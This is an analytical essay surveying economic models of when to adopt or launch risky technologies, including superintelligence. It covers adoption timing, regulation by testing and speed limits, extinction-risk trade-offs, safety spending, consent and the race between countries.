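First, they assume that damage grows at the same rate as the technology's capabilities. Better language models, for instance, write better disinformation. A sector whose damage is three times its output suffers a net loss of twice its output each year. If the sector is locked in forever, the present value of that loss is 2/0.014, or about 143 years of current output, when the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and 2/0.002, or 1,000 years of current output, when it grows by 3.8%.

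Second, delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefits when most of them lie in the future. One year of output is 1.4% of the present value of all future output from the slower technology, but 0.2% for the faster one. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption at any date falls to zero.

The first reason depends heavily on the assumption about damage. In the *Online Appendix* (2024) to their paper, Acemoglu and Lensman show that if the yearly damage in each sector is a fixed amount, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, and adoption is much quicker overall. They also drop the assumption that damage is at least as large as the new technology's output, and find that faster growth favours adoption in sectors where damage is smaller. So someone who cites rapid progress as a reason for caution needs to argue that the harm would grow with that progress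 and outweigh the benefits. This is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, but less so for students losing interest in their homework.

### What regulation can correct

Private firms use the same rule as the planner but count only the damage they would suffer themselves, so they adopt too early. In one illustration from the working paper, a firm's private damage is the square root of the damage to society. Firms in a sector that would do damage worth four times its output therefore act as if the damage were worth twice its output. With growth of 2.6%, they would finish adopting after about 31 years instead of 43.

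Firms may also adopt a new technology in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, in which case the platforms would be among the first to adopt AI when they should be among the last.

A tax on using the technology before any disaster occurs can correct both mistakes if the government sets it separately for each sector. The right tax equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. If a disaster would cause damage worth four times a sector's output and the firm counts only half of that, the tax would be about 71% of output when the estimated probability of a disaster is 20%, and about 19% after 30 years without one.

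Governments rarely know enough to set such taxes. A single tax rate for all sectors can delay adoption, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the sectors with the largest potential damage until a set date and leaving the others free to choose. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term more often means a supervised trial. They prove that if every firm ignores part of the damage, some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone. They also prove that combining it with a uniform tax generally works better than either alone.

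### Learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman defend learning by waiting, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing.

In Gans's two-period model, society chooses what share x of full use to allow in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the damage is proportional to x, and the chance of discovering the harm by the end of the period equals x. Full use is certain to reveal the harm, a tenth of full use has a 10% chance of revealing it, and no use has no chance.

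This changes the advice in the running example. Suppose full use yields 10 a period if the technology is safe and loses 30 a period if it is dangerous, with no discounting. If people could never learn anything, full use would break even at a 25% probability of danger, as before.

Now suppose they can learn by doing and can also stop. Full use in the first period gains 20 if the technology is safe and loses 30 if it is dangerous, because they stop after one period. Full use is therefore worthwhile if the chance of danger is below 40%. Between 25% and 40%, they should accept an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the technology is safe.

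If use is irreversible, the share adopted in the first period has to stay in use. With p as the chance of danger, and assuming that people expand to full use if they see no harm, the expected value is

(1 − p) × (10x + 10) − p × [30x + 30 × (x × x + (1 − x) × 1)].

If the technology is dangerous, there is a probability x that people discover the danger before the second period, in which case they remain stuck with the share x they have already adopted. With probability 1 − x they see no harm and expand to full use. The best initial share is (1 − p)/(6p), up to a maximum of 1, where p is the probability that the technology is dangerous. At p = 20%, the best share is two thirds, which has an expected value of 4.67. Full use from the start has an expected value of 4, and starting in the second period without having learned anything has an expected value of 2.

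| Chance of danger | Best first-period use without learning | Best first-period use with learning by doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | Full | Full |
| 14% to 25% | Full | Partial |
| 25% to 29% | None | Partial |
| Above 29% | None | None |

Learning by doing makes an optimist more careful here, because any part of the economy left out is still open to the later decision. It also gives a mild pessimist a reason to start, because people need some use to find out whether the pessimism is justified. If a laboratory could reveal the truth during the first period instead, the best first-period share at 20% would be zero, and waiting would be worth 8.

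Gans summarises how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with a world where nobody learns anything:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | More | Less for optimists, more for pessimists unless the danger is too likely |
| Lab learning | No change | Less for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The need to observe harm in use is a good argument for earlier adoption mainly when people can still act on what they observe. At a 20% chance of danger, being able to stop after one period raises the value of full use from 4 to 10. That gain would disappear if the first sign of danger were an absorbing bad state with a total loss of 60, because people would learn of the danger too late to avoid the loss.

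Gans points out that laboratory tests can find the direct effects of a product but may miss how people adapt to it. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once everyone uses it. A laboratory test may also overstate a harm. For example, generative AI can make student assessment more difficult at first, but over a longer period it may also provide personal tuition.

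### How large a test should be

A small test may reveal far more than its share of full use would suggest. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for this. In their model, a developer can first release an algorithm to a limited number of users, which they call beta testing. A test with m users produces information with probability

(m/k)^a,

where k is the number of users needed to be sure of learning something and a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, a test with a quarter of k users has an even chance of producing information. The information reduces uncertainty about the harm but doesn't remove it.

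When the expected harm is low, it is best to skip the test and release the algorithm to everyone. Otherwise the best test size, up to a maximum of k, is

m = k × [a × R × n/k]^(1/(1 − a)),

where n is the whole population. R is the expected later benefit per person of being able to decide with the information, divided by the expected net cost of letting one more person use the algorithm now. Suppose a is 0.5, n is a million, k is 100,000 and R is 0.1. The best test has 25,000 users and a 50% chance of producing information. If the expected cost per user doubles, R falls to 0.05, and the best test shrinks to 6,250 users with a 25% chance.

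Under these formulas, some testing is always worthwhile when immediate release isn't, because testing on the first few users yields a great deal of information relative to the harm it causes. This result follows partly from the shape of the probability formula. Guerreiro and colleagues note that if testing had a fixed cost, it would be best to neither test nor release some algorithms.

Anthropic, an AI company, provided a real example of voluntary testing in April 2026, when it announced a restricted release of its model Claude Mythos to learn about the risks before a wider release. But developers who test voluntarily still tend to test on too many people and release too much afterwards, because they bear little of the harm to others and are more optimistic about it.

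Making developers pay for the damage would solve this if everyone agreed about the risks. But a developer who thinks harm is very unlikely expects to pay almost nothing and releases the algorithm anyway. A tax based on the regulator's own estimate could correct for this optimism only if the regulator knew what the developer believed. Since optimists would owe more, developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimists.

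Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator either permits immediate release or requires a test of a given size, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw the algorithm. In their model, this achieves the best outcome without anyone needing to know the developer's beliefs. In an earlier version, also titled *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023) concluded that approval or mandatory testing was not enough, and favoured combining mandatory testing with liability. The recommended policy evidently depends on what the modeller assumes about information and beliefs.

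The 2026 model assumes that the developer can withdraw the algorithm completely after the test. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, so testing has no value. This irreversibility is more extreme than Gans's, in which people cannot give up the share they have adopted but can still decide about the rest.

### Speed limits when people learn both ways

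Some dangers become visible only after a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both conditions. People can learn by raising the technology's level, meaning how far they have developed or deployed it, or by letting time pass. A later discovery can change the meaning of an earlier one.

A firm chooses the level of adoption in each period and can never lower it. A regulator wants the level to be high if the technology is good and low if it is bad. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to expand, either because others bear part of the harm or because the firm captures a larger share of the gains.

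The recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the firm's use of the technology at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The firm pays nothing to stay below the cap but may not exceed it. The cap rises or stops rising as the regulator learns more.

In an invented example, limited use of a technology yields 5 a period if it is safe and loses 15 if it is dangerous. Full use yields 10 a period if it is safe and loses 30 if it is dangerous. The chance of danger is 20%. The danger becomes apparent only in the second period, and only if the technology is in at least limited use by then.

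| Plan | Value to society | Value to a firm that bears a third of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | 4 | 12 |
| Limited use, then full use if safe | 6 | 10 |
| Nothing, then limited use, then full use if safe | 5 | 7 |

The second plan starts with limited use in the first period and expands in the second if the technology is safe. The third plan delays all use until the second period. Without regulation, the firm would choose full use immediately. The regulator should cap use at the limited level in the first period and raise the cap in the second if no danger appears. The firm will use the technology as much as the cap allows, and society gets 6.

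But the firm may know something the regulator doesn't. Suppose private tests raise the firm's estimate of the danger to 60%. Going up to the cap is now worth 0 to the firm and waiting until the second period is worth 1, so it waits. On the same estimate, going up to the cap is worth −12 to society and waiting is worth −5. Society would prefer the firm to abandon the technology, but waiting is still better than going up to the cap. Since the firm is more eager than society to expand, any reason strong enough to make the firm hold back is also strong enough for society.

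A policy's worst-case guarantee is the lowest expected payoff society could get under it, across every way the firm might learn and every degree of eagerness that Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows. If the firm knows nothing extra, no policy can beat the regulator's best plan. Under the speed limit, society's expected payoff is never lower than under that plan, so no other policy has a better guarantee.

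"Worst case" here means the worst case over the firm's possible information and motives, not the worst thing the technology could do. In the example, the guarantee of 6 is an average that includes a 20% chance of losing 30. The guarantee also depends on the regulator's estimate of the chance of danger. A regulator who puts it at 20% when the evidence supports 60% will set the cap too high, and the theorem does not protect against that error.

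Other policies can match the speed limit's guarantee. For example, the regulator could impose the same cap and also fine firms that stay below it. A fine of 2 for holding back in the first period would push the firm with the worrying private tests up to the cap, making society worse off by 7. The regulator would want to cancel the fine when faced with such a firm, so a promise to keep it would not be credible. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator never has such a reason to replace the rest of the policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee.

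The assumption that the level can never fall matters because, if people could scale a dangerous technology back, exceeding the ideal level for a while would do less harm, and the best cap would probably be higher, as in Gans's reversible case. The model also assumes a single firm that is never more cautious than society and can't be overtaken by a rival outside the regulator's reach. The regulator must be able to measure the level and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to monitor them.

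They also mention a reason for speed limits unrelated to learning. Waiting can give people time to make a bad technology safe, for instance through safety research or new laws. Their results still hold if the technology can change from bad to good over time, as long as that change is no easier at larger scales.

### When a trial is itself safe

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses limited trials for companies that are unsure how quickly AI will improve. A company can install an AI system now, wait for better models, or run a pilot that brings in no revenue but teaches its staff how to use such systems. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when it costs no more than it is expected to add to the value of the later decision.

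In one illustration with invented numbers, the expected capability of future AI is 1.8 times today's, and a system installed now would capture a fifth of the improvement. The pilot is then worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying −0.098. If the installed system could capture four fifths instead, deploying would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice. Tewari discloses an affiliation with an AI-focused investment firm.

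In this model, the company can abandon the pilot and lose only what it spent. That assumption is reasonable for a business mainly worried about buying a system that will soon be out of date. But for a technology that may be dangerous, the main question is whether the trial's losses are limited.

In the running example, suppose that waiting teaches nothing, but a trial lasting one period may reveal a danger. Let r be the chance that a dangerous technology causes the full disaster during the trial, and let m be the chance that a trial without a disaster misses the danger. The trial itself brings no benefits, and people deploy afterwards if they have seen no danger. This plan is worth

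8 − 12 × [r + (1 − r) × m].

Deploying now is worth 4, so the trial is better only if the combined chance that it sets off the disaster or misses the danger is below one third. A trial that never misses a danger but has a 10% chance of setting off the disaster is worth 6.8. A trial as dangerous as full deployment is worth −4, because people run the whole risk for half of the benefits.

A small trial is safer if the harm grows with the number of users. Gans assumes this, as do Guerreiro and colleagues, so a trial with very few users is nearly harmless in their models by construction. The assumption suits a medicine whose side effects harm only the volunteers who take it, but not an organism that can spread by itself, since a single escape may be enough to cause the harm. For such a technology, people have to limit r by containing the trial, and making it smaller may achieve little.

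Containment can also make a trial less informative. Testing an organism only in a sealed laboratory can't reveal how it would behave in a forest, so lowering r may raise m. A trial may end too soon to reveal a slow harm, or involve too few people to reveal one that appears only when everybody uses the technology. Expanding in steps can help if each step reveals the dangers of the next before anyone takes it.

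Finally, somebody has to act on the results. Tewari recommends that companies state in advance what they would need to see before expanding a pilot and what would make them abandon it.

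## When to deploy a technology that might cause extinction

A limited trial of a technology is little help if the first serious failure could kill everyone. Researchers may still be able to make the technology less dangerous before anyone deploys it. Deciding how long to wait means weighing that possible gain in safety against the other dangers people face in the meantime, some of which the technology might remove.

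### Binder's rule

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this choice. In the model, deploying the technology carries a one-time risk, and waiting carries a background risk that continues until the technology is deployed successfully.

Let p be the chance that deployment today would cause extinction, r the rate at which safety work reduces p, and h the background hazard rate. Waiting lowers the deployment risk by r × p per unit of time. It also exposes humanity to h, but this matters only in the 1 − p of cases in which deployment would have gone well. People should therefore keep waiting as long as

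r × p > h × (1 − p),

and deploy when the two sides are equal. At that point, the chance of a safe deployment is growing at a proportional rate equal to the background hazard. If r and h are constant, this happens when

p = h/(h + r).

Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining deployment risk each year, so r = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, people should deploy once the deployment risk falls to about 0.9%. If the background risk is 1% a year, they should deploy once the deployment risk falls to about 8.7%. A government that fears its own destruction in a war might use the 1% figure even if the background risk to humanity is 0.1%. It would then deploy at more than nine times the deployment risk that is best for humanity.

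If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and, under the rule, people should deploy immediately at any risk below 100%, because a constant background hazard will otherwise destroy humanity eventually. This conclusion depends on the hazard staying constant. If people could reduce it in some other way, they might survive without the technology.

### Growth against extinction risk

Binder's model counts only survival, but people also want to be richer and live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk they should accept for these benefits. As Jones later described the problem in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

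Relative risk aversion measures this, as in Weitzman's model. For illustration, suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. A year of life at today's consumption is worth five times that consumption, and people discount future years by 3%, of which 2% is their chance of dying and 1% is impatience. The largest one-time extinction risk they should accept is then:

| Relative risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
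|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 62% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 38% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 35% |

At a value of 2, a year of life can never be worth more than 6, however rich people become, and it is already worth 5. Growth alone therefore can't justify much risk. Extra years of life can justify more, because each one is worth at least as much as a year today. Jones reports a similar result from the 2024 paper, that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, and calls it surprising.

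### How much to spend on safety

The 2025 paper is about how much people should spend to make AI safer, assuming they will develop it. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

In Jones's baseline case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety, or 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%. When he varies the assumptions at random, the average optimal spending is above 8% of GDP. Spending at least 1% is justified in most cases, even if future generations are given no weight. In some cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, spending is not worthwhile.

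The March 2025 version of the paper has a baseline figure of 15.8% of GDP for ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the value of a life. Spending that much costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. On the paper's assumptions, it lowers each person's chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The calculation appears to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but income in ten-year periods.

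A simpler test, and one easier to defend, is whether safety spending lowers the chance of extinction enough to justify its cost. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. This threshold is about two and a half times the reduction implied by the baseline assumptions, but the first safety measures people pay for may be unusually effective.

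### Why faster growth might lower the total risk

As people consume more, they value extra goods less and extra years of life more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. In Jones's summary, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell (2020, 2024) build on this to argue that humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which it is advanced enough to face serious dangers but not yet rich enough to spend adequately on preventing them. Faster growth could shorten this period.

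Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 0.5% until income has quadrupled, after which people spend enough to make it negligible. With 2% growth this takes 70 years, and the total risk is about 30%. With 4% growth it takes about 35 years, and the total risk is 16%. Even if faster growth raised the yearly risk to 0.8%, the total would be about 25%. Doubling the growth rate lowers the total risk as long as it less than doubles the yearly risk.

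The argument works for dangers that last as long as humanity stays at a certain stage of development, but not for a danger that comes from taking a particular step, such as deploying a new AI system for the first time. Faster growth may make that step happen sooner, leaving less time to prepare. The argument also fails if people remain careless when they are rich, or if the technologies they invent become dangerous faster than their spending on safety grows.

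### Surgery for a fatal condition

Other writers have compared building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will probably die within months without the operation. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that acted as people intended might find cures. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means he counts only the interests of people who exist now.

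His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. He assumes that better medicine would keep everybody's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

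(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x can be as high as 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom presents 97% as the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, but he doesn't recommend launching at that risk. His model has only two options, and waiting for a safer launch may be better than both.

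### Deriving the best launch date

Suppose existing people die at a constant rate m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p0 and falls at rate r, so at time t it is p0 × e^(−rt). The expected number of remaining life-years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt))/m1.

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and the 1/m1 years that follow. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero and multiplying by m1 × e^(m0t) gives

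m1 − m0 + (m0 + r) × p0e^(−rt) = 0.

The risk at the best launch date is therefore

p0e^(−rt) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

and solving for t gives

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If this is negative, people should launch immediately.

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and risk falling by 10% a year, the launch should come when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes about 8 months from a starting risk of 20%, and about 9.4 years from 50%. The 19% threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk, so someone who repeats the calculation a year later will choose the same launch date.

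If m1 were zero, the launch risk would be m0/(m0 + r), which is Binder's formula with an individual's death rate in place of humanity's extinction rate. If r is zero, the launch risk is 1 − m1/m0, which gives the 97% threshold.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
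| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4, an error a reader points out in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.) Waits are short when safety work is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk. Unless the starting risk is extremely high, waits are also short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

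### The death rate during a short delay

The formula assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. This lower rate is compatible with an average of 40 remaining years because most people die late in life. The harm from a short delay, however, depends on how many people die during it.

Replacing the 2.5% death rate with 0.8% lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait grows from 8 months to almost 11 years. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, which would shorten this wait a little. Still, the recommendation to launch almost immediately at a 20% risk seems to depend mostly on overstating how many people would die in the next few years.

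The correction makes no difference to the 97% threshold, which compares whole lifetimes.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

The later models allow for people who care less about the distant future, expect life to improve, or dislike gambling with their lives. If risk falls by 10% a year, they give these results:

| Assumptions, each added to the previous ones | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
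|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 15% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 25% | None | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion | 18–21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes the distant years of a very long life almost worthless. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 discounted years, compared with 18 for a life expectancy of 40 years. If people could never make the launch safer, they should accept a risk of at most 44%, less than half the original threshold.

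A better life after launch favours launching earlier, but only up to a point. With the same discount rate, even an infinitely good life would justify immediate launch only if the risk was below about 34%. Above that, waiting would give people a better chance of reaching that life.

Bostrom sets relative risk aversion over length of life at 0.26, based on studies in health economics. Someone with this value would accept an even chance of immediate death if survival multiplied their remaining life, discounted and adjusted for quality, by about 2.6. Many people would presumably refuse. With a value of 1 or more, immediate death would be infinitely bad in the model, so immediate launch would never be optimal if it carried any risk. Unlimited marginal utility caused the same problem in Weitzman's model.

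### Pausing once the technology exists

The analysis so far has assumed that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks progress may be much faster just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Researchers could then study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow once they solved the easier problems.

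In one scenario, AGI is available now, and the risk from launching it falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. The first 1.3 years remove only about half of the risk, so someone who follows the model from an initial risk of 50% still launches with a risk of about 26%.

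The model also covers cases where people can choose how soon AGI arrives. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years, safety improves by 5% a year until it arrives, and the initial risk is 20%. If people can't change the arrival date, they should pause for 3.6 months after AGI arrives, then launch at a risk of about 8%. If they can have AGI immediately, they should do so, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 10%. They would then launch nine years earlier, with an extinction risk roughly two percentage points higher.

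This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It assumes that hurrying doesn't make the system itself more dangerous. In the model, skipping ten years of development loses ten years of safety work but adds no other risk. In practice, developers in a hurry might choose a less safe design or neglect security. The reasoning also assumes that somebody will be able to pause at the end, which may be difficult if competitors have hurried too.

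The best pause also depends on the death rate during the pause. With AGI available now and an initial risk of 20%, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to less than seven months. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if medical advances cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it grows to 14.9 years.

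### Launching after safety tests

In the final model, nobody knows how dangerous AGI is when it arrives. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the current risk. These tests are weak, since a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

People should then choose a policy rather than a date, launching sooner if the system keeps passing tests and waiting longer if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year instead of 5% in the five-year phase, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%.

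Testing raises expected utility in both cases, by about 3.6% and 3.0%. This agrees with Good's theorem, since the tests are free and don't delay a launch unless the chooser decides to wait.

### The old and the young

A launch date that suits one person may be bad for another. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. In the basic model, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a launch after about four months, when the risk is 48%. Someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years, when it is 13%. The earlier date exposes the younger person to a much larger risk of losing most of a normal life, but the older person has a 72% chance of dying before the later date.

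Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. He argues that policy-makers who give extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, since old, ill or poor people have less to lose and may not be able to wait. He also expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because grandparents care about their grandchildren and young people care about their parents.

The view that someone who has lived to 70 has had a full life and has little claim to more would give more weight to the young and favour a considerably later launch. Bostrom replies that extra years may seem less valuable in old age mainly because people are often ill or lonely then. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

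Old people have a strong claim to help, but this doesn't show that they may expose others to a large risk of death to get it. A calculation of average life expectancy can't settle whether they may.

### What life expectancy leaves out

A reader in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives an extremely long life. In the second, 97% of people die so that the other 3% can live that long. Both deals give the same life expectancy, but most people would find the second appalling. The reader argues that the first is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because it will probably leave no survivors.

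Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only the effect on life expectancy, and that its result doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and letting technological progress continue.

Other readers doubt that everyone would get the 1,400 years. If only 1% of people did and the rest gained nothing, the threshold would fall from 97% to about 25%, and 99% of people would bear the risk for others' benefit. The models also assign a value of zero to the future of anyone killed by a failed launch. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the threshold would fall from 97% to about 49%. Bostrom points out, however, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everybody, so people could accept a higher chance of building one than of extinction.

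Several readers ask why superintelligence should be the only route to a much longer life. Medical research might slow ageing, perhaps with help from more limited AI, or people could preserve their bodies after death in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agrees that such progress would be a reason to wait longer, but notes that medical progress against ageing has been slow and that very few people choose preservation. His models show how a lower death rate would change the best date for deployment. They don't estimate how likely a lower rate is, which would matter a great deal to anyone choosing a date.

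### Consent

Nobody could opt out of the launch of a technology that might kill everyone, the way a patient can refuse surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom argues that such a launch requires informed consent. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree. He expects most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

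In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objects that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, or their own world to be one they understand. The analysis leaves out these preferences, which is like choosing a treatment without considering the patient's wishes.

Bostrom replies that one can analyse the trade-offs to inform a patient's choice without making it for them, and that the same is true of AI. He adds that the process deciding the outcome will probably be neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is useful to know what would serve different interests. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but not a reply to Haggstrom's point about who may act on it, since a favourable expected value wouldn't give a company the right to impose the risk on everyone.

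### Counting future generations

The most common objection is to the person-affecting view. One reader notes that earlier generations could have used the same argument to justify risking humanity's survival for a small chance of immortality. Haggstrom adds that many living people care about future generations, so a model that omits this concern doesn't represent existing people's interests either.

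Another reader doubts that the concern is strong, and cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complex view, and thinks that part is worth studying separately.

Counting future generations can change the answer dramatically. The death of an individual no longer ends most of what is at stake, because other people will be born. If the future is likely to be good and very long, the main cost of waiting is the chance that humanity dies out in the meantime. Binder's formula then applies. With deployment risk falling by 10% a year, it gives:

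| Yearly cost of waiting | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% chance that each person dies | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1% chance of extinction | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |
| 0.1% chance of extinction | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 0.01% chance of extinction | 0.09% | 51 years | 59 years |

The first row is the person-affecting result from the basic model. The other rows leave out the deaths of existing people because that loss is small compared with the loss of all future generations. Someone who is unsure how good the future will be, or how much possible people matter, should probably choose a date between the two extremes.

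Even a modest concern for future people can justify a much longer wait before launch. In one reader's calculation, existing people give up 10% of their best possible life expectancy to make the launch safer, which reduces it from 1,120 years to about 1,008. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, they can wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%. If they give up half their best possible life expectancy, they can wait at least 28 years in every case in the basic model, though the extra wait achieves nothing if safety work makes no progress.

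## Whether racing is best whatever a rival does

A government that waits to launch advanced AI more safely may achieve little if a rival launches first. Some people conclude that each side should build it because building is better whether or not the other side does.

A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes two people who argue roughly that a country should race whatever its rival does. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a treaty on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a country could easily break out of it and a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is no precedent, because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and retaliate if attacked, while a country that has held back from building advanced AI has no means to retaliate.

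### A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt

Suppose two countries each decide whether to build. If there is no ruin, a country that builds alone gets 10 and the other gets −5. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, so each expects 2.5. If neither builds, both get 0. Ruin is a bad state with no way out, worth −100 to each country, whoever causes it.

If the chance of ruin is 5% whenever anyone builds, a sole builder expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. One country's expected payoffs are:

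| 5% chance of ruin | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −2.6 | 4.5 |
| Hold back | −9.75 | 0 |

Building dominates, and the rival faces the same table. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and each expects −2.6, although each would get 0 if neither built.

At a 20% chance of ruin, building no longer dominates:

| 20% chance of ruin | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
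|---|---|---|
| Build | −18 | −12 |
| Hold back | −24 | 0 |

Each country does best by making the same choice as its rival, whether that is to build or to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. In the stag hunt story, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the other to chase a rabbit should do the same. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, meaning neither country would gain by changing its choice alone, but both countries prefer mutual restraint.

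Building against a rival that holds back gains 10 if it avoids ruin and loses 100 if it doesn't. If p is the chance of ruin, the expected value of building is 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p. This is positive if p is below the break-even probability of 10/110, or about 9.1%.

| Chance of ruin | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4% | Build | Build | Both prefer a race to mutual restraint |
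| 2.4% to 9.1% | Build | Build | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 9.1% | Hold back | Build | Stag hunt |

All of this assumes that the rival's choice doesn't depend on the country's own. If the rival would copy whatever the country did, the country would only have to compare both building with neither building, and it should hold back at 5% as well as at 20%.
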